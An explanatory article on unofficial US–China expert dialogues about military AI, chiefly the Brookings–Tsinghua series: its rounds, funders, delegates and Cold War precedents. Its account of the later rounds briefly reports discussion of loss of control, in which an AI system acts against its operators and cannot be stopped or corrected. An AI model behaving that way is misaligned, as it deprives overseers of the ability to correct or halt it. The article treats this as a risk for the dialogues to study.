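# Unofficial Dialogues Between Rival States on Military AI

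## What is a Track II dialogue, and why use one for military AI?

A Track II dialogue is a series of private meetings in which experts and former officials from rival states discuss a problem that divides their governments, without speaking for those governments. Soviet and American scientists discussed nuclear weapons this way during the Cold War. Since 2019, Chinese and American groups have used Track II dialogues to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in war, including which decisions a commander may hand over to software and how a government could show that an AI-guided weapon had struck the wrong target by mistake. The longest-running of these AI dialogues on record, between the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026.

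Such talks produce no treaties, but their organisers hope to inform the officials who do negotiate. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, because the meetings are private and most accounts of their influence come from participants.

### The three tracks

Track I is official diplomacy, in which diplomats, ministers or heads of state meet on behalf of their governments and sign agreements that commit them. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks among experts, without serving officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the name in the early 1980s, though the practice is older. Track 1.5 falls between the two. Serving officials join the experts, usually in a private capacity so that they can depart from their talking points. According to Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace, Track 1.5 meetings let officials learn firsthand how the other side reacts to their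 ideas, while talks without officials are sometimes franker and more likely to get past an impasse.

NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, takes the examples in its *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* from nuclear policy. From 2004 to 2019, two American research organisations ran a Track 1.5 dialogue with China on nuclear strategy that included both serving and retired officers and officials. NTI's own talks on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons, between American and Russian experts, are Track II.

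The boundaries leak. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II talks and ended as Track I.

### How a meeting works, from invitation to briefing

A Track II dialogue starts with a convenor. In the US–China series, an institution on each side usually recruits its own team, while in other conflicts a neutral third party often runs the meeting. In *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa notes that the costs are small, mainly airfares and meeting expenses, and that foundations and a few governments pay them. He thinks a convenor must refuse money that comes with conditions, since anyone who acts as another party's agent soon loses the participants' trust.

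Choosing delegates involves a trade-off that practitioners call the Autonomy Dilemma. Retired generals and ambassadors can get their old colleagues to read a proposal, but they tend to think like those colleagues. Outsiders think more freely but have no one to pass a proposal to. Jones does not resolve the dilemma and asks only that convenors keep the talks from becoming an exchange of official positions.

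Agendas often move from general topics to specific ones. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), the participants first sorted AI risks into categories, then discussed hypothetical incidents, such as a military AI system misidentifying civilian ships. They finished with confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notice, information exchange or a hotline that lower the risk of misreading the other side.

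Invented incidents let people discuss blame without accusing anyone. Participants in another US–China series described one to Brandi Vincent for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (DefenseScoop, 2024). A weapon from one of two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The algorithm was at fault, and the side that fired has to prove it. The players soon saw that nobody would believe the explanation in a relationship as tense as the American and Chinese one unless the military had already done extensive work on safety standards and openness. A former senior US official who took part said this persuaded the Chinese team that general principles were not enough, and the group went on to draft standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents.

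Delegates speak off the record, so they can float ideas without seeing them reported in the press, but the discussions are not secret. The same former official assumes that someone at every meeting has the job of collecting intelligence on the Americans, and does not mind, because a report sent through intelligence channels reaches the other government faster.

What the group publishes depends on how far it agrees. After a round of talks on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, the two delegations endorsed a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). When the two sides can't agree, each can write its own paper on the same question. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl explain in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did this for their vocabulary, comparing their governments' published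 definitions instead of negotiating a shared one. Parallel papers can also reduce misunderstanding. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both had published their definitions.

Finally, participants brief officials privately. Before the 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team met with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and it planned to meet with them again afterwards. Much of this contact is informal. One participant described talking to old colleagues over a beer and hoping that the Chinese delegates did something similar at home.

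### What governments gain and what they give up

Through Track II, a government can learn how a rival might react to an idea without proposing it. R. David Edelman, a former US official with seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua series, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the experts explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Governments can adopt a proposal, take part of it or ignore it. The channel can also stay open when official contacts are suspended, and it gives insight into a state that publishes little. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution and has written scenarios for the same series, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the United States had published its policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for comparable statements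 from China.

The drawback is that Track II agreements are not binding. If a dozen experts draft a code of conduct for AI weapons, no navy has to follow it and no inspector will check compliance. Deniability also makes what participants say a weaker sign of what their governments will do. When a retired general agrees that AI should be kept away from some class of target, the other side cannot tell whether he has consulted his ministry or speaks for himself, and his government loses little if it later does the opposite. A government would lose something by withdrawing an official offer, which gives the other side a reason to believe it.

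Track II dialogues can also cause confusion about whether a government is behind them. George Shultz, US Secretary of State for most of the 1980s, wrote that he more than once had officials tell a foreign government "in no uncertain terms" that Washington had nothing to do with a Track II initiative. He came to view Track II more favorably after he left office.

### Pugwash and Dartmouth

Most arguments for Track II dialogue draw on two Cold War conference series. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others called for scientists to confer on the danger of nuclear war. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Attendance was by invitation, and the members hoped to pass their findings discreetly to governments (Kraft and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences on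 Science and World Affairs*, 2020). The Dartmouth Conference followed in 1960. The editor Norman Cousins arranged it, the Ford Foundation paid for it, and the American participants included the diplomat George Kennan (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1960).

Participants have made big claims about what these meetings achieved. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, traced half a dozen arms agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to Pugwash proposals. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that he was writing to justify continued support from his government.

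Historians have studied the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 most closely. It limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. American scientists had come to think such defences were dangerous because a rival would build more warheads to overwhelm them, and because in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first so that its defences had to stop only a weakened retaliation. They made this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. The head of the Soviet delegation appears to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year.

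It is less clear whether the argument then moved the Kremlin. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study by the researcher Rani, reworks archival findings by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Rani finds strong evidence that Pugwash changed scientists' minds but only weak evidence that those scientists changed their government's. Rani thinks it about as likely that Soviet leaders gave up missile defence because their advisers no longer thought it would work as that the scientists persuaded them. The argument also did not originate at Pugwash, since the Americans brought it with them. The case therefore supports Track II as a way to carry ideas across a border, but it gives no evidence about whether Track II can produce new ones.

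Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, are equally cautious. They write that Pugwash "arguably" influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly, but that nobody can be surer because many of the files remain classified and informal channels are inherently hard to assess. The delegates' independence is also open to doubt, since Soviet and Chinese authorities selected and instructed theirs. The historian Gordon Barrett argues that China used its participation partly to hide its nuclear ambitions until its first test in 1964. John Krige, a reviewer in the same forum as Evangelista and colleagues, objects that other delegations had national strategies too.

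The evidence for Dartmouth is thinner. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reported that Cousins credited one early meeting, which coincided with the Cuban missile crisis, with setting off a dramatic chain of events. The publisher's synopsis of James Voorhees's history of the conference, on the bookseller Blackwell's website, describes the conference's impact as substantial but impossible to measure precisely.

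### AI in weapons, intelligence and command

An AI-enabled weapon system is any weapon in which AI performs a function such as steering a missile or picking a target out of its surroundings. American policy classes a weapon as an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention; Chinese usage differs. In intelligence work, AI searches material that analysts don't have time to review, such as images in the Pentagon's Project Maven. In command, decision-support systems assemble a picture of the battle and recommend what to do.

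Military writers describe human control by the person's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. These labels overstate how much control people have. People tend to accept what a machine recommends, a habit known as automation bias, and an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is only formally in the loop. For this reason, the experts in the China–Europe talks recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages.

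The security dilemma helps explain why rivals would discuss military AI. A state that arms for its own protection makes its rival less safe, the rival arms in reply, and both end up in more danger although neither wanted a fight. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua series, sees a form of this dilemma in AI. If each side believes that the other does not understand how AI fails and will rush unsafe systems into service, each has an excuse to cut corners itself. He proposed that the teams exchange memos on how they thought AI could fail. This is easier than disarmament because it requires only information, but it works only if the memos' readers have some influence on the people who buy weapons.

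Inadvertent escalation means that a conflict grows although neither side intended it to. Scholars use the term more narrowly, for a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know was there, and speak of accidental escalation when a machine malfunctions or someone makes a mistake. The Green-Land exercise shows why participants in the AI dialogues tend to combine the two. The shot that kills the pilot is an accident, but any war that followed would result from the other side's reasonable belief that it was deliberate.

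### Why AI suits unofficial talks

Edelman argued in July 2026 that Track II is useful in this field because the technology changes faster than governments can form positions on it, a complaint he now hears from Beijing as well as Washington. He says from experience that officials don't have time to sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write 50-page studies of every element, so they depend on outsiders who do. Companies and universities built the technology, so much of the expertise is outside government.

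The official talks give this some support. The two governments arrived at their first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, with different expectations of the agenda. Hass, who once handled China policy in the US government, calls the result "shambolic". He also helps run a Track II series, so he has an interest in how official talks compare with unofficial ones.

Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, gives another reason for dialogue. States spent years on norms for cyberspace, but they could not verify who kept them and ended up accusing one another. Lu expects common ground to be easier to find on AI safety because it is more technical and no government wants a system it cannot control. This argument is stronger for safety than for limits on use, since a promise to keep AI out of some military task is about as hard to check as a promise not to hack.

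Track II dialogues are also slow, but they can be faster than official talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their first glossary in August 2024, almost five years after they first met. The five recognised nuclear powers needed ten years of official discussion to produce the joint glossary of nuclear terms they published in 2022. Unofficial groups can also change topics quickly. Around 2020, participants in the series that met in Thailand were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. By 2024 they had covered testing standards and were preparing to discuss generative AI and its possible use in making chemical and biological weapons.

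## How did the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue start, and how does it work?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a session on AI and its governance that CISS arranged in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described the dialogue's origin at a public Brookings webinar on 10 January 2025. After the session, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first round met in Beijing in October 2019.

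Others trace the idea back further. Andrew Forrest founded the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy that helps pay for the series. He told the webinar that it started in the late 2010s, when he talked with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name, about the danger of an AI arms race. Meserole put the start at "2018 or so".

Meserole gave two reasons for the project. First, people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, but the two governments had almost no contact on the subject. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had persuaded many people that AI was improving fast enough to cause trouble in high-risk fields. The second reason explains why the talks have only two sides. Meserole believed that the rules restraining nuclear weapons appeared first between the superpowers and then spread to other states, so he thought AI norms should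 start with the two leading AI powers.

Xiao wanted a channel of communication and some trust between the two groups of experts. She argued that "the think tank people should go ahead" while governments were not ready to discuss the matter directly (Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, China Daily). CISS researchers Sun and Liu (2024), in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, call the project one of the earlier Track II efforts in the field.

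### Fourteen rounds

CISS usually posts a short notice after a round, and most of the dates below come from those notices. CISS (2021) reported the fifth round and listed the first four.

| Round | Date | Place | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | AI-enabled weapons |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | AI-enabled weapons |
| 3 | 31 October 2020 | Online | AI-enabled weapons |
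| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | No agenda found |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Definitions; escalation scenarios |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Lethal autonomous weapons; testing |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Not found | Set up a terminology group |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Terms; drone swarms; language models |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
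| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Terms; official AI talks; crisis simulation |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Catastrophic risks; disinformation |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers; loss of control; nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control; nuclear and biological security |

Neither institution seems to have published the date or place of the seventh round. It must have taken place before 10 August 2023, when, according to CISS, the terminology group set up at that round first met. The total number of rounds was still 14 in August 2026, when CISS posted its team's research report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), so the teams had apparently not held another round since February.

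Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, say that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations were at their lowest. The teams did average just over two a year, with 14 rounds in a little over six years, but they held only three in 2022 and 2023 combined. In those years China suspended several military channels with the United States over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The teams met three times in 2024, after Biden and Xi had met in California and agreed to start official talks on AI. Xiao told the webinar that new sanctions sometimes made the meetings harder to hold.

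The pandemic pushed the talks online from October 2020 until at least April 2022. Meserole thought it a great advantage that the teams had already met twice in person, because they could draw on those relationships when they met online. The two changes of US administration disrupted the talks less. The fourth round came three months after Joe Biden took office in 2021, and the twelfth came less than four weeks after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, though nine months then passed before the thirteenth.

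Since the first round, every in-person meeting with a known venue has been in a third country. Four of the 14 were in Munich, all in February, when ministers and generals are in the city for the Munich Security Conference. Kahl, who heads the American delegation, said the 2025 round would meet on the sidelines of that conference.

### Secrecy and money

The teams agreed at the start not to publicise their meetings, which Meserole said took pressure off the conversations and helped to build trust. They kept quiet for 14 months, though he remembered it as "a few years". On 18 December 2020 experts from both sides presented their first results at a Tsinghua forum on AI governance. The magazine Noema also published essays by Fu and by John Allen, the retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings and led the American side. Allen wrote that, with no other sustained exchange between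 the governments, the talks would be most valuable for learning how each side makes decisions about AI-enabled weapon systems. He also hoped they would find common norms.

*The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Gardels's introduction to the two essays, named Brookings, CISS, the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute as the sponsors. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, so one of the sponsors was also announcing the project.

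For the next few years the teams published little. At the fifth round, some experts pressed for ways to make the results public, and at the sixth, the two sides agreed to release them "in due course", as CISS (2022) put it. Two years later, CISS published a short progress report, *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). The separate glossaries, including Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), came out that August. Members of both delegations also wrote a joint paper, Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*. Secrecy probably made the early meetings more candid, but it also left outsiders without any text to judge for most of the series' first five years.

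The number of funders seems to have shrunk over time. In their April 2024 commentary for Brookings, Hass and Kahl credited both Berggruen and Minderoo. CISS's notices from this period mention only Minderoo as an outside backer. CISS (2023) named it as a co-host of the Milan round, and CISS (2024) thanked it for supporting the Bali round. None of these notices gives a sum.

At the January 2025 webinar, Forrest explained what he wanted his funding to achieve. His slogan is "no harm to citizens". He thinks AI could let armies strike the people who order wars instead of civilians, and that leaders would be slower to start a war if they were in danger themselves. When Kahl introduced him, he reminded the audience that Brookings is committed to its independence and that speakers' views are their own. Peter Jones's warning about conditional funding applies here, but the published agendas do not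 follow Forrest's programme closely. The early talks about which targets AI weapons should avoid come closest to it.

### What happens at a round and between rounds

Much of the work happens between the meetings. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it understood a topic, and Meserole thought the ones on how AI fails were the most useful. Later the teams set up joint working groups, including one on terminology, which first met by video on 10 August 2023, in the weeks before the Milan round. On 10 September the Chinese experts held their sixth seminar of the project to review the seven rounds so far. On 19 September the terminology group met again, went through 25 terms that appeared on both sides' lists and added international governance to the Milan agenda (CISS 2023). Xiao said the Chinese side draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who meet from time to time and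 contribute even when they cannot attend a round.

A round lasts a day or two. The fifth had just over 20 participants, most later ones had more than 30, and the fourteenth had over 40. Chinese and American experts usually take turns chairing sessions. The tenth round, in Bali, had five sessions and a crisis simulation. The participants explained their definitions of 23 terms to one another, heard speakers from both countries on the prospects of AI companies, and discussed the official AI talks, which had begun a month earlier in Geneva. They then planned the next phase of the project. Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic spoke in two sessions.

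Schneider's war games became a regular part of the meetings. She told the webinar that they began as simple invented cases, meant to get people away from their prepared lines. The two sides took turns writing them. Schneider wrote hers so that nobody could tell whether the country that made the mistake was China or the United States, and at in-person meetings the players formed mixed teams. The choice of scenarios showed each side which dangers worried the other most, and the games brought out points on which the teams disagreed or had misjudged each other. Meserole added that dinners and side conversations also mattered a great deal.

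Officials are closer to the dialogue than the label Track II suggests. According to Xiao and Zhu, the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Xiao and Zhu still call the series Track II, and the experts do the talking, but having officials listen moves a meeting some way towards Track 1.5. Delegates who know that a ministry will receive a summary also have a reason to be careful. Xiao and Zhu do not say which rounds had observers or who the observers were.

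### How the agenda moved

The first three rounds were about AI weapons, Zheng reported in *China-US relations* for the South China Morning Post when the talks became public. They covered targets and data that the weapons should avoid, rules that would fit international law, and human oversight. Fu said then that the weaponisation of AI was inevitable and the task was to find a way to govern it.

At the fifth round, the teams worked through five hypothetical cases in which autonomous systems might escalate a conflict. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons need safety mechanisms at every stage, from development to use. At the sixth, they decided to agree first on rules for using lethal autonomous weapons and then discuss confidence-building measures on that basis. Everyone accepted that any use of force must comply with international law, but the harder questions remained unresolved, because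 states interpret compliance differently and disagree about who is responsible for a violation. The participants also began to discuss how to test AI systems before militaries deploy them.

Progress on the rules was slow. The interim report of April 2024 still listed them as a task, now assigned to a working group that would simulate typical military uses of AI. One obstacle was that the experts had few real cases to discuss. Xiao and Zhu write that the teams made up their own, including autonomous weapons in space and the deep ocean and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Another obstacle was terminology. The teams started comparing definitions so they could discuss weapons precisely, and by 2023 they had a working group and a session devoted to terminology.

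The participants first discussed language models in Milan, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. They also discussed how commanders might come to rely too heavily on an algorithm's output. A year later in Venice, the main subjects were catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including in armed conflict, and AI-generated disinformation (CISS, 2024). At the twelfth round, each side defined nine of the 20 AI risk terms that they had put forward, according to the introduction to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

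The two most recent rounds went further in this direction. In Dubai, the experts discussed sorting AI risks into tiers to match safeguards to the danger. They also discussed loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. They ran exercises on threats from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They also discussed nuclear weapons, because the two presidents had affirmed human control over the use of those weapons a year earlier. In Munich in February 2026, the teams returned to loss of control and misuse, and added biological security and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (CISS, 2026).

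The topics changed partly because the technology did. In 2019 the obvious worry was a drone that picks its own target, and a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen was a remote idea. But the newer topics are also easier for rivals to agree on. A rule that keeps AI away from certain targets would limit both armies, while neither army loses anything if the two countries stop terrorists from misusing AI. In 2024, Xiao and Zhu likewise judged agreement on the broader governance of AI more feasible than agreement in the "sensitive domain of military security". Weapons are still a topic, and one of the five essays in the Chinese team's 2026 report, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), deals with military uses of AI. The others cover safety, cooperation, disinformation and the two countries' routes to artificial general intelligence.

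### A disagreement about artificial general intelligence

The panel at the January 2025 webinar disagreed most openly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas. Hass said his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about how soon it would come, or whether it would come at all. Lu agreed that he was, but stressed that he spoke only for himself. He thought the current method of using ever more data and computing would improve performance without leading to AGI.

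Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the talks through the terminology group, offered two explanations for the gap. She thought that Chinese tradition treats knowledge as something people accumulate through experience and never complete, which makes a finished general intelligence sound less plausible. She also pointed to funding: Chinese start-ups have to earn revenue quickly and so build AI into existing businesses, while American investors can wait longer for research to pay off. The second explanation is easier to check and doesn't depend on a theory of national character. Xiao weakened the first by pointing out that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about AGI among themselves.

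Schneider said that whether leaders believe a system is AGI matters more for war and peace than whether it really is, because a leader who believes it may let the system decide whether to start or escalate a war. Experts who disagree about the technology can still work on that problem together. Despite the disagreement, the thirteenth and fourteenth rounds both dealt with loss of control.

The webinar also showed what participants will not say in public. When an editor at the news site Breaking Defense asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military.

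### Interest without trust

At the webinar, Xiao said the project had met its original aims, because the experts now understood and trusted one another, but that tension between the governments had limited its progress. In June 2026 she and Edelman described the series at the UN's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva. Edelman then told Hass on a Brookings podcast that the dialogue works in a context of mutual interest, not mutual trust, since the two governments do not trust each other on AI. This is compatible with Xiao's account, which was about trust among the experts.

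Edelman thought the clearest shared interest was in keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. He mentioned biological weapons and AI-assisted hacking, and Hass added attacks on critical infrastructure. The teams' 2024 interim report had already named hackers and terrorists among the people who might misuse AI.

Hass described the progress as "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, he said, and then productivity jumps. He did not say which meetings were productive, and the CISS notices don't make this clear, because they describe nearly every round as a useful exchange. The teams' publication record is consistent with his description. They published almost nothing for more than three years after the December 2020 presentation, then released the interim report and the first glossaries within five months. Hass expected the official AI talks, which Trump and Xi had agreed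 in May 2026 to resume, to be uneven in the same way.

At a conference in Geneva, Edelman heard calls for a single world body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He saw the appeal but doubted that an international organisation could keep up when national governments already struggle to. He expects talks between the United States and China to stay at the forefront because those two countries have the most to lose. Meserole had made much the same judgment when the series began. But a dialogue between two delegations leaves out other countries, and many of the people Edelman met at the conference came from countries that, as he put it, feel they receive the rules of AI and do not write them.

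## Who takes part, and how close are they to their governments?

The best-known Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue used to work in the White House or the Pentagon. Few of their Chinese counterparts have held similar posts, but most work for state universities and institutes. Critics of Track II think this makes the conversation lopsided, because the Chinese participants speak for their government while the Americans speak only for themselves.

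### The two delegations

The Chinese team is easier to describe than the American one because CISS's April 2024 interim report ends with a list of 17 named members, followed by "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Brookings thanks "the U.S. experts involved" in its glossary but doesn't name them there, so the American names come mostly from its webinars, podcasts and commentaries.

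| Person | Career | Part in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| John Allen | Marine Corps general; commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, 2011–13 | Led the American side at the start |
| Colin Kahl | Under secretary of defense for policy, 2021–23; Stanford professor | Leads the American delegation |
| Ryan Hass | China director on the National Security Council, 2013–17 | Helps run the series from Brookings |
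| R. David Edelman | Technology adviser in the Obama White House; now at MIT | Member for seven years |
| Chris Meserole | AI scholar at Brookings; later head of an AI industry body | Helped start the series |
| Fu Ying | Vice foreign minister; chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, 2013–18 | Chaired CISS when the series began |
| Xiao Qian | Deputy director of CISS | Member since the first round |
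| Sun Chenghao | Fellow at CISS | Member |
| Dong Ting | Fellow at CISS, working on technology and security | Joined through the terminology group in 2023 |
| Lu Chuanying | Cybersecurity scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Member |
| Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling | Retired senior colonels, formerly at the National Defense University | Members in 2024 |
| Liu Chong | Directs a security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | Member in 2024 |

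Two other regular American names, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and the war-game designer Jacquelyn Schneider, are scholars of military affairs.

The former officials on the American side came to the dialogue after they left government. Hass managed Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit to Washington. Edelman spent years in a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity and compared Track II to it on the Brookings podcast. Kahl, who moved the fastest, was the Pentagon's top policy official until July 2023, and nine months later he and Hass were explaining the series to the public. Meserole went into industry, and by January 2025 he was running the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to work on the safety of their most advanced models.

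Fu Ying, who took up the Brookings proposal on the Chinese side, is harder to classify. She had left the foreign ministry years before the first round met in October 2019, but she was still a vice-chair of the legislature's foreign affairs committee. That committee has little power over Chinese foreign policy, but it is part of the state, so she was not simply a former official.

The only people on the 2024 list with a military rank are the two retired colonels. Both had worked in research or teaching at the university that trains China's senior officers, whereas Allen had been a wartime commander. Most of the others on the list are academics, including a specialist in military law and a professor who runs a laboratory on how people work with computers. Nine of the 17 people listed held a CISS title.

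### Do the Chinese delegates speak for themselves?

American analysts have complained for years that their Chinese counterparts recite official positions. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* (2019) collects many of these complaints from 2018 interviews with 17 analysts at 11 American think tanks. The analysts described Chinese colleagues who kept to talking points for fear of trouble at home if they said anything unusual in front of their peers. One analyst had moved away from Track II dialogues because the Chinese side had little to offer "beyond the Xi catechism". Some Chinese visitors brought barely disguised "shopping lists" of questions, presumably from officials in Beijing, more often before a summit. A Chinese scholar told one analyst that someone writes a report after every meeting with an American expert.

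Chinese rules encourage this caution. At the time of the interviews, a Chinese institution needed central government approval to host foreign participants, and officials could vet the topics and the guest list. Scholars could generally make only one foreign trip a year. Meeting in third countries avoids the hosting rule but not the travel limit, and the AI dialogue had three meetings abroad in 2024. If the limit still applied, either officials made exceptions or different people went each time. An exception would suggest that someone in Beijing wanted the talks to continue.

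Liu Chong works for the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which the Hoover Institution describes as having links to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. These links give the Americans good reason to expect some of what they say to reach the ministry, as the former official in DefenseScoop's story about the Thailand meeting already assumed. The links don't show that Liu himself reports to the ministry.

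The interviews are limited evidence about the AI dialogue because the interviewers spoke only to Americans, a year before the series began, and about subjects ranging from cyber policy to Tibet. Still, some of what CISS members say in public fits the pattern. In CISS's June 2026 report, Xiao calls on Washington to change its mindset and stop treating China only as a rival, but makes no comparable request of Beijing. When a CISS delegation went to Geneva that month for UN consultations and Track II meetings, the centre wrote in a notice that its members were "sharing China's perspectives".

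The Americans can also sound like advocates for their government. At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Schneider praised the United States for its forward-looking policies on the ethical use of AI in conflict. Lu then said that China was very concerned about an arms race and was holding itself back. Schneider's claim is easier to check because she could point to published policies, but neither speaker needed instructions to defend their own side.

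Chinese delegates also depart from the official line. Lu and his colleagues disagree openly about whether artificial general intelligence is coming. A former US official who took part in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop about a tense exchange over acceptable error rates, in which a Chinese participant proposed a 75 per cent safety level. When the Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he replied, "One dead American?" The former official thought he might have been joking, but a ministry is unlikely to have written the remark for him.

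CSEP's *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, a study of how useful such exchanges are to India, concludes that delegates who only recite set narratives still give visitors a view of the party-state's priorities, and that the meetings can carry signals when official relations are tense. It also finds that India's more varied think tanks can look fragmented next to a Chinese delegation with one message. An American team could have the same problem, since its members don't have to agree with one another.

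*Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a report by the German institute MERICS, similarly recommends that Europeans engage with Chinese think tanks as long as they understand the think tanks' position in the political system. Visitors who don't understand it may absorb Beijing's messaging without noticing. In the AI dialogue, this risk is greatest where the two teams write jointly, because readers may take an official Chinese phrase for the conclusion of independent experts. The decision to publish separate glossaries partly avoids this problem.

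### Closeness can help

If Chinese experts are close to the state, their ideas may also have a better chance of reaching it. According to MERICS, the work of official think tanks feeds into the party-state's deliberations on foreign and domestic policy. An American professor who persuades a Chinese delegate may therefore indirectly influence those deliberations.

*Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry, 2025) traces ideas from experts' writings into official Chinese statements. It finds that experts' influence depended on both how close they were to the state and how strongly the leadership was asking for advice. Mokry judged closeness from things like advisory posts, state research grants and contact with officials, and demand for advice from funding, policy documents and speeches. From 2015 the party asked think tanks for more input, and analysts at provincial and municipal institutes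 with few ties to Beijing helped shape its programme for reforming global economic governance. After 2016 the state tightened control over universities and wanted less advice from scholars, but those with strong official ties still influenced policy.

Lu's employer in Shanghai is among the institutes she classes as distant from the state, so "close to the government" describes some members of the Chinese team better than others. CISS doesn't fit neatly into her scheme because it is a think tank inside a university, and the party was asking more of think tanks while restricting academics.

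China's leadership seems to want advice on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina reports in *China, US launch AI dialogue* that just before the May 2026 summit, the party newspaper People's Daily named AI safety as a shared challenge for China and the United States. It adds that experts' views, including Xiao's, are not official policy but help shape the debate inside China. By Mokry's measure, this is a good time for a Chinese AI expert to be heard.

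When an idea appears in a scholar's article and later in a speech by Xi, though, her method doesn't show whether the scholar influenced the speech or correctly guessed where policy was going. Her cases also come from economic governance and China's broad diplomatic initiatives, so they don't show that experts can reach the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces and would have to approve any limit on AI weapons.

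Former American officials have a different kind of access. The Hoover Institution describes think tanks in Washington as "governments in waiting", whose staff take official posts when a new administration arrives and often return when it leaves. Kahl knows how the Pentagon makes policy because he was in charge of it. Former officials can also gain access to officials abroad. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs a separate series, reported in October 2025 that its delegation of former officials and experts had met senior Chinese officials as well as Chinese experts (*NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*).

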